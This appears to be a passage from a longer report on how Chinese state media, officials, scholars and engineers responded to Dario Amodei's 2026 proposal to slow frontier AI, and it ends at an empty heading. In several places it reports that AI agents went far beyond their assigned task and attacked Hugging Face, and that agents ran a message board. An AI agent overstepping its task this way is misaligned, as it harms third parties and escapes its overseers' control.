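Amodei's plan would eventually need China's cooperation, but a Chinese newspaper attacked it within a day. Over the next three days, state media described the slowdown as a way to contain China. The government's spokesman gave only a short answer at a press conference, criticising talk of threats and confrontation but taking no position on how fast anyone should develop AI.

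### Who said what, and when

On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson replied on 9 September that distillation was normal practice and called the accusation "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The ministry wasn't answering Amodei, who published his essay three days later.

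Some coverage confused the two disputes. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the ministry had called the essay itself "further proof" of American hegemony and had thereby treated a blog post as White House policy. But the question the ministry was answering, as translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), was only about the agencies' accusations.

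The "Cold War" wording came from a Global Times commentary on 13 September. The Chinese text is reproduced in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Taking aim at Chinese AI: America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script". English reports mostly used "playbook" instead of "script". Reuters, in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), and the Associated Press both attributed the phrase to the newspaper. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. Its commentary therefore carries some authority, but it isn't a government statement.

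On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Reuters about the calls by Elon Musk and others to slow frontier development, and about the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could threaten national security. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to the translation in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

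The Chinese version, in United Daily News' *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, is slightly different. Guo criticised people for "spreading various threat narratives", a natural way to describe claims that China is dangerous, whereas "fearmongering" sounds as if he was dismissing fears about AI itself. His Chinese words could also cover those fears, but he more likely meant the claims about China, because half of the question was about China as a threat.

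| Date | Who | Standing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | Government | American accusations of distillation |
| 13 September | Global Times commentary | Party newspaper | Amodei's essay as a Cold War plan |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Government | Threat narratives and confrontation |
| 14 September | China Daily editorial | State-owned English-language newspaper | The motives of Amodei, Altman and Musk |
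| 14 September | Xiang Ligang, Liu Shaoshan and Xiao Qian | Experts quoted by the Global Times | Contradictions and commercial motives in the essay |
| 14 September | Hu Xijin | Former Global Times editor, writing under his own name | The slowdown as a cage for Chinese AI |
| 16 September | Ma Jihua, Li Yong and Zhou Mi | Experts quoted by the Global Times | The shared aim of both American camps |

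The experts don't speak for the government, and the Global Times, a party newspaper, chose which of their words to print. Xiang and Ma comment on the telecoms industry, while Li and Zhou study trade. Only Liu, who works on AI for robots, and Xiao, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, specialise in AI. The six experts' comments are better evidence of how the newspaper wanted readers to see the slowdown than of what Chinese AI researchers think.

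### Was the slowdown a plan to contain China?

The Global Times commentary argued that Amodei's essay disguised terms for containing China as a rational appeal for safety. The terms it listed were a ban on selling China powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights. It said Amodei wanted to cut off China's supplies and widen the gap before negotiating a joint slowdown.

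The list is accurate. Amodei wrote that such measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online quoted the passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a republished Global Times report. But Amodei did not hide any of this, and even Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, wrote that Amodei's aim of restraining China was open and strong.

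It is harder to show that containment was the purpose of the slowdown. A government that wanted only to hold China back could tighten export controls without slowing any American company. The embedded evaluators and common safety standards that Amodei proposed would apply to American companies first. The Global Times commentary did not mention these proposals or the attack on Hugging Face that had helped persuade him. The newspaper later counted 12 mentions of China in his essay of about 3,800 words.

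Hu's explanation is more convincing. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the danger from AI. But he thought American companies had a second problem, because Chinese models were almost as good as theirs and much cheaper. He thought a slowdown combined with tighter controls on China would help with both. His explanation fits the two stated aims of Amodei's essay, although Amodei defended the controls on national security grounds and did not mention protecting his company's sales.

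Amodei made the suspicion more likely by putting both aims in one proposal. *美大佬喊「AI煞車」*, in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, says that slowing down for safety might seem reasonable by itself. Once Amodei tied it to export controls and an American lead, it became part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

State newspapers had been making the same accusation for months. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked Anthropic's May policy paper for advising Washington to slow China's AI development instead of seeking dialogue. Hu Dingkun's July commentary in the same newspaper, *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (2026), accused American officials of using safety as an excuse to keep advanced models from the rest of the world.

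Hu Dingkun had two recent examples of US restrictions. On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and for a time no foreign organisation or citizen could use them. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. These restrictions gave Chinese readers a reason to expect that another American safety proposal would also limit what they could use. The safety concerns may still have been valid, since a model that is good at hacking is dangerous in the wrong hands.

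### Are the restrictions moving from chips to software?

A China Daily editorial argued that the United States was turning to software because its limits on chips and equipment had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the editorial named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as examples of competitive models built by Chinese companies despite those limits.

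The newspaper was right that software was getting more attention. The American agencies and Amodei had called for action against distillation within a few days of each other. But this was in addition to the limits on chips, which Amodei also wanted to tighten. Saying those limits "failed" is also too strong, because Chinese companies can build good models and still progress more slowly than they would have with more chips. They have far less compute than their American rivals, and most estimates put them several months behind.

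The commerce ministry separately accused Washington of applying a double standard to distillation. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies that have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also said Washington was using security agencies to protect the interests of a few companies.

Distilling Chinese open-weight models is different from the copying Amodei objected to, because Chinese developers publish those models for companies around the world to use, whereas the American developer had not authorised the copying. The ministry partly answered this by saying that some American companies abuse their market power by imposing unfair terms, including restrictions on where customers can be. Even if the terms should be different, that doesn't show that Chinese companies kept to the existing ones. The ministry's general denial also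 didn't address the detailed figures that Anthropic has published about Alibaba.

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted "constructive and professional discussions" through the AI dialogue that Trump and President Xi Jinping had already agreed to hold. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

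### Does the plan exclude China?

China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily also compared the companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing who can join. The Global Times claimed that shutting China out would make AI more expensive to develop and increase the risk of losing control of it.

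Amodei agrees that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", and the third step of his plan is to seek it. His plan therefore doesn't exclude China entirely, but the comparison with a club fits its second step well. American and allied companies would agree on safety standards among themselves, and China would join later, if at all, under rules it had no part in writing.

Starting with a few companies could make sense because they can agree on common tests sooner than two rival governments can negotiate a treaty. Chinese officials could also examine how the rules worked before deciding whether to accept them. But if Washington offered the finished rules as the only terms for cooperation, Beijing would have good reason to call them American rules. Amodei's essay didn't make clear how much of the rules China could change.

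Xiang Ligang thought the plan contradicted itself, because Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. But the two aims can be compatible, and governments have often negotiated arms limits with rivals they were trying to stay ahead of. Amodei fears that China might agree to slow down and then break the agreement, and a lead would give the United States some protection if it did. Xiang's criticism is more convincing as a prediction of how Beijing will respond, since Beijing has less reason to trust a partner that is also trying to weaken it.

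The Global Times presented open models as the Chinese alternative to an exclusive club. It said Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*. Open models give people in many countries access to cheap AI, but their developers lose control of the safeguards. Hu Xijin called the claim that open models are more likely to get out of control "pure nonsense", but gave no reason.

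### Did the companies want better rules and higher valuations?

China Daily called the essay and the endorsements from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited about American AI.

There is little evidence that Altman and Musk planned the appeal with Amodei. They supported it quickly, but neither endorsed his whole plan, and their companies compete with Anthropic for customers.

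Favourable policies are a more plausible motive, since the voluntary White House accord suited the companies better than a strict law would have. But Amodei called in his November essay for public authorities with the power to stop a training run, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Anthropic's lobbying for weaker rules is better evidence for China Daily's claim than anything in Amodei's September essay.

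Liu Shaoshan, who according to the Global Times once worked with Amodei, gave the most detailed account of the financial motive. He argued that if people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they stop seeing an AI developer as an ordinary company and start treating it as "strategic infrastructure". Governments then give it more attention, competitors find it harder to enter the market and investors value it more highly. Xiao Qian added that Anthropic faced competition from cheaper Chinese open models and would benefit if Chinese companies had less access to American technology.

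Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw AI. But Liu's account would be just as true if the warnings were correct, because a company that builds technology capable of threatening national security would be strategically important, and its owners might profit from saying so. The motive is therefore a reason to want independent evidence, and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which Anthropic had no part, had provided some.

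The Global Times also relied on Western critics. It quoted, via the BBC, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. It also quoted a passage from The Atlantic describing how sceptics would see the essay as a marketing pitch. By 17 September, ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) was presenting the sceptics' view as The Atlantic's own.

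### Do both American camps share one aim?

On 16 September the Global Times claimed that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown only appeared to disagree, because both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) focused on remarks by House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had said that the United States couldn't accept a moratorium without losing its advantage over China.

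Ma Jihua told the newspaper that American officials wanted to keep their country dominant, while the companies were using talk of a slowdown to stop competitors from catching up. Li Yong thought both groups believed AI would largely determine whether American hegemony lasted. He called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies that had invested huge sums without gaining an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi blamed zero-sum thinking, in which Americans assume that a stronger China would treat them as they would treat China.

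This is partly true, because Amodei, Trump and Bessent all want the United States to stay ahead. Their disagreement about using part of that lead for safety work may look like a minor tactical dispute to people in China.

The difference between the two policies matters because if American companies used their lead to slow down, Chinese companies would have time to catch up. A country that only wanted to stay as far ahead as possible wouldn't slow down.

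The argument also does not account for many of the people involved. Soares and the signers of the 2025 statement object to any country building superintelligence, including the United States. Some opponents of a slowdown don't want to contain China either. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for example, wants to sell it more chips. Qi's article also did not mention that Amodei had proposed cooperating with China, which the newspaper had reported two days earlier.

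"No company will actually slow down", Ma said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Taken literally, his prediction was wrong, because OpenAI had already paused some training and Anthropic later postponed a pretraining run. But the companies kept releasing new models, so his doubt that restraint would go very far was reasonable.

### What did Chinese readers hear about the danger?

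The main accusations were much the same in Chinese and English. English quotations from the Global Times commentary closely follow the Chinese text, including its claim that the United States wanted to use technological barriers and control over the rules to hold China back. The Chinese version opened by saying that the appeal seemed to oppose *neijuan*, a popular term for exhausting competition in which nobody gains. Chinese readers know the word from complaints about their own industries, so the newspaper was making the slowdown sound sensible before arguing that it was a disguise.

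That commentary also told Chinese readers that the rapid development of AI had brought security risks, ethical problems and a danger of losing control, which all of humanity had to face together. It objected to Amodei turning this shared problem into a political one.

Hu's column was harsher about Amodei and more specific about the danger. Hu accused Amodei of being obsessed with geopolitics and told readers never to lower their guard against him. He also described people he knew who installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on a separate computer so that it couldn't steal their bank passwords or do something they hadn't expected. He thought the companies' ability to control agents was falling behind the growth in their computing power, which is close to the first premise of Amodei's argument.

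English-language readers heard more about cooperation. China Daily, which writes mainly for foreigners, ended its editorial by asking China and the United States to work together "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and pointed to their planned talks on AI safety. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) had already combined complaints with a similar offer. It accused American companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI, while its experts called for the two countries to cooperate on development and governance.

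The Global Times quoted Xiao Qian on Anthropic's commercial motives, but her comments in the newspaper didn't show that she also took AI safety seriously. Three months earlier, she had written an essay in the Tsinghua collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) saying that China and the United States shouldn't neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation.

The government also acknowledged the danger. On the day Guo spoke, a Chinese standards body warned about recursive self-improvement in an updated safety framework. Officials could have welcomed Amodei's concern about AI while rejecting his export controls, but Guo's reply mentioned only the threats and confrontation. Officials would still have found a joint slowdown awkward to support, because Amodei was asking China to accept limits while it was in a weaker position, and he wanted to weaken that position further.

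His November essay did little to remove that objection, because he still wanted to keep the export controls. Senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown two days later at a forum in Hong Kong.

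## What do Chinese scientists, scholars and technology writers say?

The advisers in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown but did not call it a plot against China. They discussed self-improving AI more openly than most of the state press had, and some of their proposals overlap with Amodei's. Scholars, engineers and technology writers in China hold a wider range of views. Few prominent ones are fully independent of the state, because they work at public universities or government-backed laboratories, and some advise the government.

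### The Hong Kong forum

The panel met on 2 December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day, and other outlets mostly repeated its account.

Gao Wen gave the bluntest answer to Amodei and Altman. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao wanted regulators to focus on making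 AI systems trustworthy.

As an exception, he would let regulators restrict systems that might go beyond their original design or change their own goals. This exception could be broad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far outside the task OpenAI had given them, and an AI that builds its own successor might give it goals that no person chose. Nobody reported whether Gao would stop developers from building such systems until they could control them, or act only after a system had misbehaved. The first position is close to the conditional pause in Amodei's fifth principle, and the second is much further from it.

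Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned of a problem with any rule like Gao's, which is that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. Xue is dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua. If he is right, regulators can't rely on developers to tell them which systems are dangerous. They would have to test models repeatedly during training or keep developers well below the level that worries regulators. Either would probably slow development somewhat, though Xue is not reported to have said so.

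*Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that Xue said stronger oversight of how models behave might be better than slowing down. That would fit his warning, but the English accounts don't include it, so it is weak evidence of his view.

Gong Ke, executive director of the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, objected to who was asking for the slowdown. According to the Free Press Journal, he said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. But companies that want to go faster have vested interests too, and the market rewards them for speed. Evidence and market forces can also conflict. The attack on Hugging Face was evidence for more caution, while customers and investors were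 still waiting for the next model.

Gong offered civil aviation as an example of an industry with strict safety rules and plenty of innovation. The example supports slowing more than he seems to have intended. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for more than a year, starting in 2019, while engineers continued to design aircraft. Amodei and others mean something very similar when they talk about halting a model whose safeguards fall short.

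The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Gong called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. But aircraft engineers choose each part and can usually explain what it does, while AI developers train a model and then have to find out how it behaves. So the fact that people built it is only modest reassurance that they can control it.

Gong's most practical proposal was compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which Amodei also wants. Gong suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. The definition would matter because a rule that covered only incidents causing damage would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' message board when one of its teams noticed it in May.

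After Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments announced a way to notify each other of incidents, but its current status is unclear. The panellists saw incident notification as a good area for cooperation. They also reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, so they and Amodei disagreed mainly about the remedy.

### Fudan's doubts about a joint pause

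Some Chinese scholars had examined a slowdown well before Amodei's September essay. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai responded to the idea of a coordinated pause, which Anthropic had raised on 4 June. They noted that Anthropic had attached strict conditions. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would all have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part.

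Yao and colleagues saw three obstacles to this:

- Developers can train models secretly in private data centres, and outsiders can't easily detect better algorithms. Some of the work is also moving behind military secrecy. In May the US Defense Department agreed with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks.
- Developers would produce several generations of models while governments were still negotiating, so the agreement might regulate capabilities that were already out of date.
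- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

The last obstacle is the least serious for a pause at the frontier, because very few developers have the chips and money to build the most capable models. The second obstacle is partly a reason to start negotiating sooner, which the employees asked for in their July letter.

The first objection is much better, and the point about military networks strengthens it. Using a finished model on a classified network is different from training a new one there. But if armies came to depend on frontier models, they would have more reason to hide the next ones, and the American military is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors in.

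Yao and colleagues devoted much of their analysis to Anthropic's motives. They described a "safety narrative" that Anthropic had built up through limits on military use, regular reports about the misuse of AI, the restricted release of Mythos Preview and a new research institute. They thought the timing of the pause proposal was suspicious:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Late May | Raised $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion |
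| 1 June | Filed confidentially to sell shares to the public |
| 4 June | Called for laboratories to consider a coordinated pause |
| 9 June | Released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |

This sequence is a good reason to be suspicious, but Yao and colleagues are suspicious of almost everything Anthropic does. They treat its restraint as branding and its new models as hypocrisy, so the company could have done little to persuade them. They also contrast the June proposal with the 2023 pause letter, which Amodei did not sign, though he has since explained why he thought a pause made little sense then.

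The dispute over Anthropic's military work is a useful test, because the company's restraint cost it money. Anthropic forbids using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the Defense Department asked it to drop both limits, and it refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Yao and colleagues present the dispute as a core part of the safety narrative. Anthropic did gain a reputation from it, but it could have got good publicity for much less money.

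Their stronger criticism is that those two limits mainly protect Americans and put few restrictions on foreign intelligence work. Yao and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. People in China have a good reason not to want Anthropic designing the rules, even if its warnings about AI are true, because their own networks are likely targets.

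Yao and colleagues relied on Western sceptics when discussing the danger itself. They quoted Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, who said Anthropic had shown only that programmers were working faster with AI tools under human supervision. They also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks today's language models lack the understanding of the physical world needed for AGI. METR's study of Anthropic's faster progress came out five months later, so the Fudan analysis reflects Chinese doubts in June and may not reflect what the same scholars would say now.

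It ended with a joke about the export controls that the US Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models on 12 June. Yao and colleagues wrote that perhaps Trump and his commerce secretary had read the pause proposal closely and decided to act before it was too late. The serious point behind the joke is that a company that tells its government a technology is dangerous can't choose which restrictions the government will impose. The order barred only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, but the company withdrew both from all its customers in response.

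### Would American pressure backfire?

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the same Fudan centre and a professor of American studies, thinks American pressure could produce the kind of competition Washington fears most. She spoke to the news site Guancha in August, a month before Amodei's essay, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Her centre published a translation of her remarks as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

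Cai said that Chinese companies are now trying to catch up with closed American models. If the United States shut Chinese models out, the companies might instead compete by building a worldwide community of users and developers around open models. Success would then depend less on having the most capable model and more on how quickly AI spreads and how many people use it, so a few months' lead at the frontier would be less valuable.

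But Cai didn't think pressure would automatically make China stronger. She expected higher costs at first, then a push to replace American technology, and perhaps a large improvement in capability, but only after a long process. If Chinese companies merely duplicated each other's work or settled for poor substitutes, the pressure could make the gap permanent. She also pointed out that Moonshot AI admits in its technical report on Kimi K3 that the model is behind the best American ones. Her account is more careful than China Daily's claim that the limits on chips had failed, although she agrees that they didn't keep Chinese models from approaching the frontier.

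She is just as cautious about cooperation, which she thinks works best when a risk crosses borders, neither country can handle it alone and neither has to reveal its most sensitive technology. Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons meets those conditions. So do shared tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, or whether AI agents depart from what people asked them to do. That last failure led to the Hugging Face attack, so Cai and Amodei want research on the same problem.

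A speed limit on frontier development would probably fail her third condition, because each country would have to show inspectors how its best models were improving. Cai expects core capabilities, training data and advanced chips to stay out of negotiations for now. The lowest levels of Amodei's ladder, which begins with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, fit her criteria better than the levels that would slow development.

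Sun Chenghao, who studies security at Tsinghua, suggested a way to tell safety measures apart from attempts to hold China back. In *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义* (2026), a report by the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao on China's response to calls for a slowdown, he accepted that Amodei's restrictions could be justified on security and intellectual property grounds. But he said they would easily turn into competition policy if they were ultimately judged by whether they delayed Chinese progress.

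Amodei's proposals only partly pass this test. Protecting model weights from theft keeps out criminals and spies from every country, so it makes sense even if it has no effect on China's progress. Limits on chip sales are meant to slow China, and Amodei considers slowing China a safety measure in itself. That view depends on trusting American companies to use the extra time well, and Sun's readers in China have little reason to trust them.

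Sun thought the two countries agreed that safety matters but disagreed about how to balance it with development and who should write the rules. He wanted them to start with limited risks that both want to avoid and can check.

### What Chinese readers see of Western warnings

Many people in China had read detailed warnings about advanced AI before the September essay. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. All four predict that AI far more capable than humans could arrive within a few years:

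| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles found |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead with a government project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | Countries may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 |
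| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

About 85% of the sources, or roughly 52, took no position on the essay they described. Duff found the coverage serious and often sympathetic. AI Era, a popular technology account on the social media app WeChat, summarised Amodei's essay faithfully the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant". On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of the essay had nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to passengers deciding where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

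Chinese readers were much less likely to learn what the essays said about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between China and the United States, although it was central to all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, whose plot depends on the competition, and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. Each had just over 20 articles about it, so these shares represent about 13 and four articles.

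Some writers and editors removed or obscured references to China and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). AI Era published a timeline of *AI 2027* that left out the events involving China. A headhunting company translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News, a financial site, translated almost all of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. It kept his general warning that authoritarian governments could misuse AI.

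Duff thinks the writers and editors probably made these choices themselves, because the original essays were freely available in China and some articles discussed the Party directly. Fear of censorship is one likely reason. Another is that readers of technology news may be more interested in what AI can do than in geopolitics.

These findings are good evidence that warnings about losing control of AI reach technically educated people in China. They are weaker evidence that those people agree, since an article that takes no position could appeal to readers who think the idea is absurd. Duff looked only at sources that discussed the essays, so the sample can't show how many Chinese technology writers ignored them.

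Duff published the study in May and saw no coherent state-led account of advanced AI in China. That view became harder to defend after September, when the Global Times and China Daily attacked Amodei's essay within two days. Readers who had seen Amodei presented as gentle in January now learned that he wanted to cut off China's supply of chips. This surprised them partly because translators had removed his views on China, and some may have felt misled.

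The Paper, a state media outlet, did not follow the Global Times, even in September. Its article *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026) asked whether AI expansion would slow, and introduced the American debate as a response to AI agents overstepping their limits and to a former Anthropic employee's warning of an AI catastrophe.

Guancha took a position between the two. In the headline of *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), it complained that Americans bring China into the argument whether or not they want to slow AI down. The article described Silicon Valley as afraid of both losing control of AI and losing to China. But it also summarised all three steps of Amodei's plan, reported his hope for a speed limit that everyone would accept, and cited a Reuters columnist who thought AI might already be getting out of control.

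Some people in the Chinese technology industry evidently found Amodei persuasive. Hu Xijin, the former Global Times editor, began his column by addressing people in technology circles who saw the slowdown as a way to protect humanity. He said he respected them but argued that they had overlooked geopolitics. He would have had little reason to answer a view that nobody around him held, though his remark doesn't show how many people did.

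Hu replied that AI is still part of geopolitics, not the other way round, so he wanted to judge a slowdown by how Washington might use it. This is reasonable as long as AI remains a tool that governments control. Amodei's supporters expect that to change within a few years. If they are right, a government that judges every proposal by its effect on its rival could miss a danger to both countries.

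### Engineers and company leaders

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who reportedly worked on the company's V4.1 models, objected for a different reason. He wrote on WeChat in September that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI open and cheap, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026). He feared that a few companies would control the best models and that ordinary people would find it harder to improve their position in life. He compared this to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

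NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* describes Liu as rejecting the case for pacing. But in the reported parts of his post, he discusses who should have powerful AI and doesn't dispute that developers could lose control of it. By comparing AI with the bomb, he assumes that it is dangerous enough for it to matter who gets it first. Amodei makes the same assumption, with China in the role that Liu gives to Anthropic.

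The comparison also fits badly with Liu's own solution of releasing models openly, since few people would have wanted the design of the atomic bomb published in 1945. Open release prevents a few companies from keeping AI to themselves, and Liu said he stayed at DeepSeek partly because it publishes its models for anyone to use.

Supporters of a slowdown should still answer Liu's worry about concentration. Amodei's plan would leave the same few companies in the lead. Outsiders would check how safe their models are, but not how much the companies charge or who can use the models. If the leading companies kept their best models private while they worked on safety, access would become more unequal for a time. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies to offer older, well-tested models cheaply.

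Chinese companies showed no sign of slowing down in the autumn. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that they released 16 models in one month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot AI had closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Their investors, like those of their American rivals, expected new products. But the number of releases doesn't measure progress at the frontier, because a company can release several small models without building anything more capable than its last one.

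The leaders of these companies often say they are already held back. Several of them spoke at a summit in Beijing in January, eight months before Amodei's first pacing essay. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, names chip production as a main bottleneck, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. To these leaders, a request to slow down may sound like a request to give up the little speed they have.

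Yao Shunyu also said that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. He thinks they can reproduce a proven method within months, but too few of them risk looking for a completely new one. This supports the view that Chinese developers would slow down somewhat if American ones did. His opinion carries some weight because he is a leading Chinese researcher criticizing his own industry. But companies can change their habits, and a long American slowdown would give them a strong reason to take more risks.

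### What censorship and translation hide

People in China can safely accuse an American company of trying to contain the country, but it is much riskier for them to argue that the Communist Party can't be trusted with powerful AI, or to support a foreign proposal that party newspapers have just attacked. Public statements therefore probably overstate how united Chinese opinion is. It is unclear whether scientists who stay silent agree with Amodei. Many probably oppose a slowdown for the same reasons as Huang and Sacks in the United States.

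Remarks that do little to help the speaker's own side are usually the most informative. Examples are Hu's statement that he believed Amodei wanted to reduce risk, Cai's refusal to promise that American pressure would make China stronger, and Yao Shunyu's criticism of Chinese researchers. Outsiders can learn less about Gao's private opinion from his insistence on development, because it matches what the government wants to hear, but it is still important evidence of the advice Beijing receives.

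Translation removes more detail. Only a few sentences of Liu's Chinese post reached Spanish-speaking readers, through an English newspaper report. Outside China, Gao is known mainly for three words, although his exception for systems that rewrite their goals matters more for policy. The Fudan centre also chooses which work to publish in English, and foreigners are more likely to read those pieces than anything that appears only on WeChat.

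### Three positions

The people quoted here mostly fall into three groups, although some of them fit more than one:

| Position | Who comes closest | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is exaggerated | Yao Xu and colleagues in June, through the Western sceptics they quote | No pause led by companies |
| The danger is real, but slowing down is the wrong response | Gao; Gong; Hu | Trustworthy systems, limits on particular models and, for Gong, compulsory incident reports |
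| Slowing down is acceptable if every country does it | Perhaps some of the technology workers Hu addressed; nobody at the forum, as far as its remarks were reported | The same limits for China and the United States, with reliable checks |

Sun and Cai are between the second and third groups, since they support joint work on specific risks but haven't called for a slowdown. Liu doesn't fit easily into any of the groups, because his main concern is who owns the technology.

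The second group is the largest and the most important for Amodei's plan. Its members already accept rules that could stop a particular model, and such rules would slow development if enough models failed to meet them. Better evidence about self-improving AI could therefore bring them closer to Amodei without a change in their principles.

Members of the third group would still have to agree on what a mutual slowdown means. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and both countries drop to half speed. China would then need 16 months instead of eight to reach the level of today's American models. Americans could call that equal treatment because both countries slowed by the same proportion. Chinese negotiators could answer that it would keep their country behind for twice as long, and might agree to slow down only once they had caught up.

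## Does Chinese policy match the commentary?

Newspapers and advisers can reject a slowdown without giving anything up, so their statements are weak evidence of what China would do. Its rules, industrial policy and diplomacy are better evidence. In 2026 Chinese regulators wrote detailed guidance on keeping AI agents under control. In the same year, the government promoted AI adoption across the whole economy, and companies kept building stronger models.

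### The September framework

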